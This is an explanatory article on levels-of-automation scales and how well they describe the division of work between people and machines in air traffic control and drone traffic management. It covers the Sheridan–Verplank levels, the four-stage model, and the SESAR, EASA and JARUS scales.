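# Levels of automation in drone traffic management: how well they describe who controls the airspace

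## Air traffic control, drone traffic management and the division of work

Levels of automation are positions on a scale that runs from a person doing a task alone to a machine doing it alone. Aviation bodies apply them to air traffic control, in which licensed controllers keep crewed aircraft apart, and to the newer field of drone traffic management. This is a network of rules, services and mostly automated data exchange that keeps low-flying drones clear of each other and of other aircraft. It is usually abbreviated UTM, for unmanned aircraft system traffic management, and Europe calls its version U-space.

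Air traffic control and drone traffic management involve much the same jobs. Someone or something has to know where the aircraft are, notice when two of them are heading for the same place, and change the path of at least one. Engineers call each job a function, and the division of work, authority and responsibility among people and machines an allocation. The definition includes authority and responsibility because the person or machine doing the work may not hold them. For example, a computer may choose a drone's route while a company, or a person who never saw the route, is responsible for the flight.

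### How a controller keeps aircraft apart

A controller is responsible for a sector, a block of airspace with its own radio frequency. For surveillance, the controller watches a screen that shows each aircraft's position, height and speed, based on radar and position broadcasts from the aircraft. Conflict detection means looking for pairs of aircraft that will come too close, which for airliners in cruise typically means within five nautical miles of each other with less than 1,000 feet between them vertically. The controller then radios a clearance, an instruction or permission to climb, turn or hold a height, and the pilot repeats it back so that the controller can catch a misheard number. Before the aircraft reaches the edge of the sector, the controller hands it over to the neighbouring controller and gives the pilot the new frequency.

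Software helps with several of these jobs, for example by flashing a warning when two tracks converge. But one controller still makes the decisions and sends them over one radio channel. Those decisions depend on what psychologists call situation awareness: knowing what is happening in the traffic, what it means and what will happen next. A controller who can read every symbol on the screen but cannot predict which two aircraft will meet in four minutes has only part of it.

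*Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (Lundberg et al., 2021), a Swedish design study that used a traffic simulator and workshops with air traffic control staff, puts the method's limit at about 7 to 15 aircraft in a sector at once. That limit is for traffic that moves slowly across the screen because the distances are long. Drones over a city cover short distances, so they cross the screen quickly and can run into many possible conflicts in a short time. The number of pairs to check also grows much faster than the number of aircraft, from 105 pairs for 15 aircraft to 499,500 for 1,000 drones.

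Adding controllers and giving each a smaller sector would not help much, because the extra handovers would offset the gain. A drone flying at 20 metres a second crosses a two-kilometre sector in 100 seconds, which leaves a controller little time to accept it, look at it and pass it on. Lundberg and colleagues point out that while drones are few, each can have its own height or block of air, and nobody needs to watch for conflicts continuously. This separation stops working once companies have to share the space.

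DroneXL (2026) reported an internal figure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, of 38 million drone flights in the United States in 2024, or about 104,000 a day. This count overstates the problem of managing traffic, because a pilot who can see the drone can steer it clear of others by eye. The difficulty comes from flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight, which parcel delivery depends on. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, names interest in such flights as one cause of growth in the commercial fleet. The FAA expected that fleet to pass one million drones by the end of 2025.

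Radio is also an obstacle, because a remote pilot, the person responsible for one or more drones in flight, may have many in the air and can hardly hold a separate conversation with a controller about each. In a white paper from NASA (2025), a group of specialists explored whether such flights could operate with less air traffic control, or none, and so avoid the need for voice contact.

### Who does what in drone traffic management

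The FAA concluded that it could not expand its existing air traffic control system to serve drones at a reasonable cost. Its *UTM ConOps V2.0* (2022), first issued in March 2020, sets out the alternative. This concept of operations is a planning document that describes who will do what in a system that does not yet fully exist. NASA's earlier framework had outside managers running delegated parts of the airspace, whereas the FAA kept authority over the airspace and left companies to coordinate their flights within it.

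The operator, usually a company, plans each flight, shares the plan and is responsible for staying clear of other aircraft. The remote pilot watches the flight and intervenes if something fails. A service supplier tells the operator about other flights in the area, helps remove conflicts and exchanges messages with other suppliers. An operator that meets the requirements may act as its own supplier. The FAA writes the rules and assesses in advance whether an operator's whole set-up, including its people and suppliers, can perform well enough for the area. It also publishes airspace restrictions through a data gateway. It can ask for flight data at any time, but in normal operation the suppliers send it none, and its controllers provide no service to drones below 400 feet.

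The FAA's later *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) moves the human roles further from the aircraft. Under a proposed rule known as Part 108, the company would be responsible for safety instead of an individual pilot, and its staff would not need a pilot's certificate. An operations supervisor would oversee the whole operation and staff training. A flight coordinator, who is more directly involved with the aircraft, would be needed only if the drone's design requires one. On 3 December, four days before the legal deadline for the final rule, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under federal review.

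Europe gives the supplier a somewhat stronger position. A member state designates a zone as U-space airspace after assessing its risks, and drone operators in the zone must use four services from a certified supplier: identification of drones over the network, information about airspace limits, flight authorisation and traffic information. So the European supplier authorises the flight, whereas in the American concept the operator arrives at a conflict-free plan with a supplier's help. Where a U-space zone lies in controlled airspace, air traffic controllers can temporarily close part of it to make room for crewed traffic. In May 2025, ANRA Technologies became the first company to receive a supplier's certificate from the EU's aviation safety agency.

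### Two deliveries and an ambulance helicopter

Suppose two companies deliver parcels over the same American suburb, below 400 feet and outside controlled airspace. Company A wants to fly east from a warehouse, and company B wants to fly north from a pharmacy. Their routes cross above a main road.

Company A files first. An employee, or more likely the ordering system, gives A's supplier a destination and a time. The supplier's software requests the other suppliers' plans for the area. It then plots a path through space and time, adds a margin for the drone's navigation error, and produces a series of volumes, each a block of air with an entry time and an exit time. One volume covers the crossing from 10:04 to 10:05. Nothing overlaps it, so the plan is accepted and the other suppliers can now see it.

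Company B's plan puts a drone over the crossing from 10:04:30 to 10:05:30. B's supplier finds the 30-second overlap, and B's software delays take-off by a minute. This is strategic deconfliction, the removal of conflicts between planned flights before take-off. B could also have moved the route sideways or changed its height. If none of that had worked, the two companies could have negotiated through their suppliers. Nobody needs to look at a map. Companies around Dallas already coordinate flights in this automated way. The FAA first accepted such services, from the drone companies Zipline and Wing, in July 2024, according to *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper the US government submitted to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency.

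B gave way because the system works on a first come, first served basis, and the plan whose check finishes first wins. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (Jessen, 2025) shows how a supplier with a slow network connection can lose a slot to one with a faster connection, even though the slower supplier's customer asked earlier.

If the road had been in controlled airspace near an airport, the companies would also have needed the FAA's permission. Software compares each volume with a map of preset height ceilings and approves the flight if it stays below them. If the flight would go above a ceiling, the operator can ask for a further review, which FAA staff decide manually.

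A's drone takes off and flies itself. Its supplier's software compares the drone's reported position with the planned volumes, which is called conformance monitoring, and warns other operators if the drone strays. A's remote pilot watches the drone, perhaps along with several others. This is an example of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and limits, a machine works within them, and the person monitors it and steps in when necessary. When the US government wrote its ICAO paper in September 2025, the FAA was still planning to add conformance monitoring to the shared network, so for now this part of the story is closer to the concept than to everyday practice.

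Suppose a car then crashes on the main road and an ambulance helicopter sets out for it. The FAA's 2020 concept works through a very similar case. Staff at the ambulance company ask a supplier that serves emergency services for a volume reservation, which is a block of air with a start and an end time. Software confirms that the company has the right to ask, fills in a template and sends the reservation to the other suppliers and the FAA. Those suppliers alert the customers whose plans overlap it, and no controller is involved in clearing a path.

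The reservation does not close the airspace either. Each operator or remote pilot may continue if confident that it is safe, for instance because the drone can detect the helicopter, or may leave the area or land. Company B can easily wait, since its drone is still on the ground. Company A's drone is already in the air, and rerouting it requires a new conflict check and may disrupt flights that the helicopter did not affect. In the FAA's version, an inspection drone moves out of the way, and its new route conflicts with three deliveries that the reservation had not affected.

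The check itself may take too long. Jessen simulated a restriction that forced 40 planned flights, spread over two suppliers, to file new plans while one drone already in flight had 60 seconds to find a new plan. When the 40 requests came within 30 seconds, the slower checks took nearly 30 seconds each, because every newly accepted plan changed the shared picture of the airspace and forced suppliers in the middle of a check to start again. A check that slow would use up half of the airborne drone's 60 seconds, not counting the time to work out a route, accept it and send it to the aircraft. The scenario was hypothetical and the simulated suppliers could neither reroute nor negotiate, so the figure is better evidence of a weakness in the design than of how long checks would take in a real city.

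If the helicopter arrives before the warning, the remaining safeguard is detect and avoid, which means sensing nearby aircraft during flight and manoeuvring clear of them. A camera on the drone, a radar on the ground or a receiver for the helicopter's position broadcasts may detect the helicopter. The FAA's concept then allows the remote pilot to steer the drone away after an alert from the system, or the drone to turn by itself as programmed.

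Who has to give way at that point is unsettled. Under the proposed Part 108, drones would yield to any aircraft that broadcasts its position and to any that is using an airport or heliport. Ryan notes that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would in some circumstances have to yield to drones, except in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. An ambulance helicopter landing at a roadside with a failed transmitter could therefore be required to avoid a parcel drone that its pilot can barely see, because a roadside is not a heliport. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026. The industry is also divided. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* describes a difference between Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter over strategic and dynamic deconfliction.

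The people in the helicopter scenario include the helicopter's pilot and the ambulance staff who requested the reservation. The FAA's 2020 concept leaves open how many people at the two delivery companies take part. It defines the operator as a "person or entity", and a footnote to the scenario adds that the operator's steps may run automatically, through the supplier's software, according to preset rules and preferences. "The operator decides to land" can thus mean that a remote pilot considered a warning, or that software applied a rule someone set months earlier. The operator is responsible in both cases. The concept also often uses the term "shared situational awareness", mostly to mean that everyone has access to the same data. A remote pilot with a dozen drones could have all of that data on a screen and still not know that one of them is about to meet a helicopter.

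### Why engineers and regulators wanted a scale

Words like "operator" and "automated" are too vague to guide a design. An engineer has to decide which functions to give to software and what the remaining people will need to do their part. Lundberg and colleagues expect that once software manages the movements of individual drones, a human traffic manager will focus on restricted areas, contingencies and the overall traffic load. That job differs from an air traffic controller's and requires different displays and training. An ordered scale of automation levels offered a compact way to name and compare such designs, and to test in experiments how people's performance changes as the machine takes over more of the work.

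Regulators also need a common measure of how far each drone operation relies on a human. The FAA tries to match the strictness of its oversight to the risk of each kind of flight, and in its 2025 concept it accepts that responsibility for some aspects of safety will shift from people to systems. But drones and the ways of operating them vary so much that the agency considered a single certificate for the people who run them impractical. With an agreed scale, an inspector might compare two companies' systems and see which one relies on a person to notice a nearby helicopter.

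## The ten-level scale and the four stages of a task

Long before anyone managed drone traffic, engineers drew up an ordered scale of automation for underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed what engineers knew about operating these vehicles from a distance, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. They worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under a US Navy contract.

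Divers were then risking their lives at the depths they reached, and nobody could build a robot that did such work alone. But engineers could give a computer part of the operator's job. One program from the MIT laboratory took a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the mechanical hand on the nut and pressed a button. The computer gave the nut half a turn, pulled, measured the resistance and repeated the cycle until the nut came free. It then put the nut in a box and returned control to the operator, who could also take over earlier by pulling on the control stick.

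Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels state how much of a job like this the computer has. In the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a panel of specialists carried the levels over to air traffic control, in roughly these terms:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It cuts the options down to a few.
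4. It recommends one.
5. It recommends one and carries it out if the person agrees.
6. It announces what it will do and goes ahead unless the person stops it in time.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports only if it judges that the person should know.
10. It acts alone and takes no notice of the person.

The steps on the scale change different things. From level 2 to level 4 the computer does more of the work of finding and narrowing the options, but the person still chooses. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person agrees, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects, so at level 6 it can go ahead when the person isn't paying attention. From level 7 to level 9 the computer does the same work, and only the rule for telling the person about it changes.

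The panel cautioned that its scales were qualitative and relative, and "not intended to be dimensional, ordinal representations". An ordinal scale puts things in order without saying how far apart they are, like finishing places in a race. But the panel labelled the ends of the table "high" and "low", and it argued that designers should keep a task at the lower levels when its outcome is uncertain. For example, a controller's handover of an aircraft to a colleague is predictable, while a clearance is less so, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. This advice only makes sense if the levels are at least in order.

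### A level for each stage

The panel thought the ten levels best fitted one part of a task, choosing an action. In Sheridan and Verplank's original wording, even the lowest level had the person hand the job to the computer to carry out. The panel therefore added a separate scale for information. A system ranks high on this scale if it filters and calculates a lot for the controller, for instance by greying out irrelevant aircraft or working out how long two aircraft have until they meet.

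The panel added a simple switch between manual and automatic for carrying out the action. A controller who accepts a suggested clearance can speak it over the radio or send it as a data message with a single keystroke. The switch exists only at the lower levels of decision automation, because at higher levels the computer acts on its own choice.

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a function into four stages, based loosely on how a person handles information: acquiring it, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so the level can be high at one stage and low at another.

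The model is meant as a procedure for designers. A designer proposes a level of automation for each stage, then considers how it would affect the workload, situation awareness and skills of the people who remain. Next, the designer assesses how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and revises the levels if these checks reveal problems.

At the early stages of a task, a higher level of automation can mean that the operator sees less. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA (Wickens, 2021), illustrates this with a cockpit aid for avoiding collisions. The aid's level is low if it displays all the nearby traffic and high if it displays only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. At the deciding stage, a low-level aid offers the pilot a choice between climbing and turning left, while a high-level aid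 tells the pilot to climb and may also fly the climb itself.

Endsley and Kaber proposed a rival list of levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the year before the four-stage model appeared. Engineers had usually assigned each task either to the person or to the machine. Endsley and Kaber explored levels in between as a way to keep operators involved, so that they would know what was going on and could cope when the automation failed.

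Endsley and Kaber also divided the task into four parts: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each part belongs to the person, the computer or both. Parasuraman and colleagues let designers combine levels freely, but Endsley and Kaber picked ten combinations and numbered them from manual control to full automation, which gave experimenters ten definite conditions to compare.

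### Profiles that have no order

When each stage has its own level, an allocation is a profile of four numbers. A company that raises at least one level and lowers none has automated more. But if one profile is higher at some stage and lower at another, comparing them stage by stage doesn't show which is more automated overall. Mathematicians call this a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked.

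For simplicity, this example uses the same ten-level scale at all four stages. It compares two designs for keeping aircraft apart, A = (9, 7, 2, 1) and B = (6, 6, 6, 6), where the numbers give the level of automation at each stage in order.

In design A, the software gathers the traffic data and shows the controller only what it selects (level 9). It identifies which aircraft are in conflict and reports the result (level 7). It then lists the possible manoeuvres (level 2), and the controller picks one and radios it without help (level 1). In design B, the software tells the controller at each stage what it is about to do, then does it unless the controller stops it in time (level 6).

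A has a higher level of automation than B at the first two stages and a lower one at the last two. Which ranks higher overall depends on how the levels are summarized, because A has the higher peak (9 against 6) but B has the higher average (6 against 4.75).

The disagreement matters in practice because inspectors may have different questions about automation that can't all be answered with a single number. An inspector who asks whether a system can move an aircraft without a person deciding to will worry about B. Another may ask how much each system relies on a person to notice a nearby helicopter. A hardly does, since the controller may see the helicopter only if the software passes it on, while B at least gives the person a chance to object to what the software has left out.

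Ten levels at each of four stages make 10,000 possible profiles. In theory, most pairs of profiles cannot be ranked stage by stage. If two levels are picked at random for one stage, the chance that the first is at least as high as the second is 55 per cent. The chance that this holds at all four stages is 0.55 to the fourth power, or about 9 per cent. Since either profile could be the higher one, a stage-by-stage comparison ranks about 18 per cent of pairs and leaves about 82 per cent unranked.

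The true share is probably much lower, because real designs are not random. Engineers tend to automate the gathering of information before they automate decisions, and a computer that acts on its own decisions needs a way to carry them out.

Even on a list that experts chose by hand, a higher level does not always mean that the computer does more at every stage. At level 3 of Endsley and Kaber's list, batch processing, the person thinks up and selects the actions and the computer implements them. At level 4, shared control, the computer helps to generate options, but the person takes back part of the implementing. Three of the nine steps up the list give the computer more of one kind of work and less of another. The numbers still work as labels for experimental conditions.

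### How "degree of automation" puts profiles in order

Psychologists faced this problem early, when they tried to compare experiments. One laboratory might vary the level of a decision aid, while another compared an aid that analysed information with one that chose actions. To pool the results, they needed a common idea of more and less automation, which they called the degree of automation.

By this measure, all else being equal, automation is greater when the level is higher, when the automated stage comes later in the task, or when higher levels are combined with more automated stages.

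The rule about later stages is new. A stage-by-stage comparison cannot rank a system that helps only with analysis, (1, 6, 1, 1), against one that helps only with choosing, (1, 1, 6, 1), but the degree of automation puts the second higher. This assumes that a machine takes more from the person by taking over a choice than by taking over an analysis. Many people would agree, because the choice determines how the aircraft moves. In many experiments the assumption has little effect on the ranking, since the system that automates a later stage also automates the earlier ones.

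The rules still do not rank A and B, because A has higher levels at early stages and B has higher levels at late ones. Researchers who use the measure accept this limitation. To rank such a pair, they would need to know how many levels at one stage equal one level at another, and they doubt that anyone can measure this. Their pooled analysis of 18 experiments avoided the problem because none of the experiments compared such a pair.

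In its cockpit example, Wickens's talk represents the degree of automation as a single progression, from a low-level aid at the early stage to a high-level aid at the late stage. Two other designs do not fit this progression. One displays only the most threatening aircraft, and the other displays everything and then suggests climbing or turning left. It is hard to say which of these two is more automated without first deciding the purpose of the comparison.

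Anyone who insists on a single number for A and B has to add assumptions. The obvious method is a weighted average. Give the four stages weights w₁ to w₄ that add up to 1. A's score minus B's score is then

3w₁ + w₂ − 4w₃ − 5w₄.

If no stage weighs less than the stage before it, the result is always negative. This is because 3w₁ + w₂ is at most 4w₂, which is at most 4w₃, so subtracting 4w₃ leaves zero or less, and subtracting 5w₄ takes the total below zero. Anyone who averages in this way and holds that later stages matter at least as much as earlier ones must therefore call B more automated. Someone who cares mostly about who notices the traffic could choose weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which give A a score of 6.9 and B a score of 6.

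The average also treats every step on the scale as the same size. Suppose a regulator thinks the step from 6 to 7 is worth four ordinary steps, because from level 7 up the person can no longer stop the machine before it acts. The levels keep their order, but A's 9 becomes a 12 and its 7 becomes a 10. With equal weights, A totals 25 against B's 24, so the ranking flips although neither design has changed.

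The degree of automation is still a sensible way to order designs that mostly differ in one direction, which is what its inventors used it for. But when someone treats it as a general measure and applies it to designs like A and B, the result depends on weights and spacings that nobody has measured.

### The delivery conflict, stage by stage

The two parcel companies and the ambulance helicopter give a more concrete case. The function is resolving a conflict, and the case includes three versions of it. In the first, parcel company B's flight is delayed before take-off. In the other two, parcel company A responds to the helicopter's reservation, with the remote pilot choosing the response in one and a preset rule choosing it in the other.

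| Stage | Company B's plan, before take-off | Company A's drone, pilot chooses | Company A's drone, preset rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software fetches the other suppliers' plans (8) | Software receives the reservation and shows it (7) | Software receives the reservation and shows it (7) |
| Analysing it | Software finds the 30-second overlap (8) | Software finds that the route enters the reserved air and alerts the pilot (7) | Software finds that the route enters the reserved air and alerts the pilot (7) |
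| Choosing an action | Software picks a one-minute delay (8) | Pilot chooses to continue, leave or land (1) | Software applies the company's rule and tells the pilot (7) |
| Carrying it out | Software files the new plan and holds the drone (8) | Drone flies the manoeuvre once the pilot commands it (5) | Drone flies the manoeuvre and the pilot hears afterwards (7) |

The numbers are rough. The 8s apply only if an employee could look up what happened but nobody sends a report. If the supplier's software sends a notice every time, they become 7s. Ratings at the top of the scale depend on such details, which a company could change in an afternoon without altering the software that resolves conflicts.

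The three profiles can be ranked. The planning software has the highest level at every stage, the preset rule comes next, and the arrangement in which the pilot chooses is never higher than either. A single level describes two of the three quite well, because each of those two has the same level at every stage.

An average describes the middle column badly. The profile (7, 7, 1, 5) averages 5, and level 5 on the original scale means that the computer recommends an action and carries it out if the person agrees. In this arrangement, the pilot gets a full account of the problem but no help with the solution, which is roughly the opposite of what "level 5" would suggest to someone designing the pilot's screen.

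It may also be unclear which column applies, because "the operator" in the FAA's 2020 concept can be a pilot or a preset rule. At the choosing stage, a pilot would be at level 1 and a preset rule at level 7.

The order no longer holds when air traffic control is included in the comparison. In a 2021 talk, Wickens distinguished two tools that help controllers with conflicts. A detection aid warns that two aircraft will come too close, and it can help even when it is right only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. A resolution aid recommends a manoeuvre, which the controller can accept or reject. Resolution aids were not yet in service at the time of the talk.

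Suppose a controller has both tools and still gives clearances by voice. The software shows the traffic (7), flags the conflict (7) and recommends a climb (4), and the controller radios it (1). The remote pilot's levels are (7, 7, 1, 5), so the controller gets more help with choosing an action and less with carrying it out. Neither arrangement is more automated overall, yet a common scale for air traffic control and drone traffic management would have to compare them.

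### Six conditions for a single level

A single level can still be a fair description of an allocation, provided that the following conditions hold.

1. One scale can rank the arrangements that people want to compare.
2. One person and one machine share the work. Sheridan and Verplank had an operator and a computer in mind. The parcel deliveries involve two companies, their suppliers, the FAA and an ambulance service.
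3. Functions are what the allocation divides. A level says how much of a job the machine does, so it does not fit an arrangement that divides the aircraft instead, with some under a person and the rest under a machine.
4. The division stays the same over time, and it is the same for setting goals as for choosing actions. A company that writes a landing rule in March has made a decision that its software applies in September.
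5. The person can really perform the role that the level names. A veto at level 6 is worth little if the pilot has four seconds and eleven other drones to watch.
6. The level predicts how well the person and the machine perform. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the idea that a higher degree of automation (DOA) helps more when the system works and hurts more when it fails, but they accept that its application to complex real work settings is an open issue.

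The condition about ranking fails logically, because profiles do not form a single order. The comparison of the controller with the remote pilot shows that the exceptions can be ordinary cases. How often the condition fails in practice depends on the systems people build.

Jamieson and Skraaning criticise the whole approach in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), drawing on two decades of simulator studies of complex process control. They report that industrial plants combine so many separate devices, such as controllers, scripts and protection systems, that assigning a configuration to an ordinal level is "a speculative endeavour".

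They also cite an FAA working group that studied how airlines manage cockpit automation. Several airlines had started by giving their pilots a fixed scale of automation levels. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the display that guides their steering in different combinations, and the airlines found that these combinations could not be ranked in a single order. They dropped the scale and let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. The case shows experienced users trying a single order in service and giving it up, though it does not test the 2000 model directly because it concerns cockpit features rather than the four stages.

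Defenders of stages and levels can fairly reply that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens never claimed a single number was enough when they presented their model in 2000. They gave each stage its own level because one system can be high on one stage and low on another, and the National Research Council's panel had already denied that its scales were ordinal. On this reading, the critics' complaint applies to people who used the 1978 list, or an average of the four levels, to measure the whole system.

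The reply is correct about what the 2000 model claimed, but it also concedes that the profile describes the allocation and the single level does not. The defenders have not always kept to profiles either, since the degree of automation again ranks the cases its rules cover in a single order. David Kaber, co-author of the 1999 list, later raised concerns about how useful such models are in design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of these concerns.

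The 2021 talk contains one such simplification, which keeps only two stages: analysing the situation and choosing an action. This reduces the share of random pairs that nobody can rank from 82 per cent to about 41 per cent. Designs A and B become (7, 2) and (6, 6) and still cannot be ranked. The controller with a resolution aid now outranks the remote pilot, (7, 4) against (7, 1), but only because the simplified model leaves out the stage at which the drone flies itself.

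Jamieson and Skraaning also object to the opposite approach, in which researchers use a separate hierarchy for every stage or system function. Researchers who do this may end up describing unique arrangements without making general predictions that a designer could use. This is a real drawback, but a description can still be useful. A designer can see from the profile (7, 7, 1, 5) that the remote pilot needs help with choosing, which the average of 5 doesn't show.

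A single scale can therefore work for a family of designs that lie along one path, where each step up adds automation at one or more stages without reducing it at any other. Even the longest path from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (10, 10, 10, 10) includes only 37 of the 10,000 profiles. An authority that adopts a single scale is in effect choosing one such path, and any design off that path will get a number that describes a different design.

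## Levels in official use for air traffic and drones

Several aviation bodies each use a single numbered scale that runs from manual work to full automation. The scales serve different purposes, so their numbers don't match. SESAR JU, the European public-private partnership that develops new air traffic technology, uses levels to plan what controllers will do in 2035 and 2045. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, uses them to sort artificial intelligence (AI) by how much it leaves to people. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that drafts recommendations for drone rules, uses them to describe individual functions of a drone operation.

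As a result, "level 2" has three meanings. At SESAR's level 2, software proposes a solution and the controller has the final say. At EASA's level 2, software can decide and act by itself while a person oversees it. In JARUS's simplest example of level 2, the pilot picks a speed and the machine works the throttle to hold it.

### SESAR's timetable for controllers

SESAR JU's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025) is Europe's long-term plan for air traffic management (ATM), which includes both the controllers' work and the planning of traffic flows. An annex to the plan, SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, gives the person a different role at each level:

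- At level 1 the person is an "enhanced decision-maker". Software shows an overview of all the feasible options, and the controller makes every decision.
- At level 2 the person is a "director". Software does all the calculations and offers its best solution, which the controller evaluates and, where necessary, improves.
- At level 3 the person is a "supervisor". The controller decides which tasks or situations the software will handle, and can override it.
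- At level 4 the person is a "safeguarder". The system runs by itself under supervision. If it detects that it may be about to leave the conditions it was built for, it suggests a return to level 3 or lower.

Up to level 2, the controller decides on each solution, while at level 3 the controller decides who or what will produce the solutions. In SESAR JU's example, the controller chooses which aircraft the software should guide, so the work is divided by flight instead of by function.

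At Level 4, a person supervises, but the design relies heavily on the software to detect when a situation is becoming too complex for it and to request help.

In the plan, SESAR JU expects European air traffic management still to be at level 0 in 2030, at level 2 in 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, at level 4 in 2045. The 2035 target relies on tools such as automatic speech recognition, better prediction of flight paths and displays that direct the controller's attention. By 2045, most routine messages would pass between machines, and voice would no longer be the main channel. Controllers would qualify on a system instead of on particular sectors, so they could work over a wider area.

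Level 0 in this plan includes some automated help. Controllers in Europe already have software that warns them of conflicts, and SESAR JU expects machine learning to help with flow planning, control and airport operations by 2030, while the system as a whole remains at level 0. On the ten-level scale and the JARUS scale, by contrast, the lowest level means that the person gets no help.

In 2012 Luca Save and Beatrice Feuerberg published a taxonomy for the SESAR programme with a separate set of levels for each of the four stages of a task, so a tool received a profile of levels rather than a single one. The Master Plan's 2020 edition, as SESAR JU described it, instead included an automation model that mirrored a five-level one. The plan aimed to deliver a system that could handle both crewed and uncrewed aircraft by 2040. A single level per date is easier to put on a timeline than four, but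 it describes a continent's air traffic system only roughly.

### EASA's levels for artificial intelligence

SESAR JU notes that simple tasks can reach a high level of automation without AI. EASA's levels, by contrast, apply only to AI, and a conventional program has no EASA level even if it does its whole job without a person. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) described four broad levels:

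- At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information in the background. No user deals with it directly, and it has no link to a decision.
- At level 1, AI helps a person to obtain information, analyse it or decide.
- At level 2, AI makes decisions or takes actions automatically, and a person oversees it.
- At level 3, AI runs an operation with little or no intervention by a person in real time.

SESAR JU's roadmap refers to six EASA levels because EASA divides each of levels 1, 2 and 3 into A and B. At level 1A the AI adds to what a person can perceive and understand, and at 1B it helps the person choose. At 2A it works towards the user's goal, while at 2B the person and the AI share a goal and can adjust who does what as they work. A person is still there to step in at 3A, but not at 3B.

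Level 2 is broad enough to include both software that gives the person a few seconds to object and software that acts first and reports afterwards. Sheridan and Verplank gave these two separate levels.

An EASA level can already affect what a manufacturer has to prove. EASA publishes its guidance in "concept papers" and says it applies the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product because the general rules do not cover it. EASA wants the amount of evidence to reflect the safety risk and how far people rely on the output, as well as the level. A tool whose results someone else checks fully and independently may need no approval of its own.

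On 10 November 2025 EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents them as a response to the requirements in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would adapt this general framework to the rules of each aviation field.

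EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this rulemaking, bases the work on the agency's guidance for levels 1 and 2. The guidance for level 3 is still a draft, which EASA (2026) released on 3 June 2026 in the third issue of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft covers operations in which the person is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic.

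EASA does not treat a level of automation as proof that the person's role works. In its September paper, it warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggested that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions and who remains responsible when automation is advanced.

### JARUS's levels for drone functions

JARUS published its scale in 2023 as part of a method for judging how automation affects the safety of a proposed drone operation. EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* illustrates the six levels with one small function, airspeed control.

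| Level | The person's part | Airspeed as an example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual operation | Does everything without support | Pilot works the throttle with no speed reading |
| 1, assisted operation | Does the task with information from the machine | Pilot works the throttle and sees the speed and its limits |
| 2, task reduction | Leads, but shares control and monitoring | Pilot sets a speed and the machine works the throttle |
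| 3, supervised automation | Watches continuously and can intervene | Machine sets the speed while the pilot supervises |
| 4, manage by exception | Need not watch, but must be available | Machine sets the speed and alerts the pilot if it passes a limit |
| 5, full automation | Gives directions beforehand and normally cannot intervene | Machine sets the speed and nobody expects the pilot to watch |

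The method also sorts control by the person's place in the "loop" of giving inputs and checking results. At levels 0 to 2, the person is in the loop and does both. At level 3, the person is on the loop and monitors a machine that does both. At level 5, the person is off the loop and does not monitor the machine.

Level 4 does not fit well into the popular division between pilots in, on and off the loop. The pilot is not on the loop, because nobody has to monitor the function in real time, but is not fully off it either, because the system can alert the pilot at any moment that it needs help. Level 4 is also the arrangement that lets one pilot look after many drones, so the division works least well for the case drone companies most need it to describe.

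The pilot's workload at level 4 depends on how often the software requests a takeover. JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) proposes counting these requests per hour of operation as an indicator of a function's resilience. Level 4 could cover both a function that requests help once per drone every ten hours and one that requests it ten times per drone every hour. A pilot with twelve drones would get a request about every 50 minutes in the first case and every 30 seconds in the second.

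JARUS is stricter than the other two bodies about what a level may describe. It writes in its white paper that "ultimately systems aren't automated, rather functions are automated." EU Drone Port gives the example of a drone that follows a person. Sensing the person, controlling the flight and responding to obstacles can each have a different level, and the follow-me mode as a whole can have yet another. Each level also applies only within an operational design domain, the set of conditions the function was designed for.

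The white paper warns that levels can oversimplify a whole system, and that some functions, such as being responsible for the safety of an operation, may never become fully autonomous. But it proposes using levels for whole aircraft and whole blocks of airspace. It defines three groups, based on the levels of the functions a drone needs to fit safely into the traffic, such as staying clear of others and managing its flight path. The group is "legacy" if those functions are at levels 0 to 2, "machine-aided" if they are at levels 3 or 4, and "automated" if all of them are at level 5. Authorities could then attach a group to an existing class of airspace, for example to create "controlled machine-aided" airspace.

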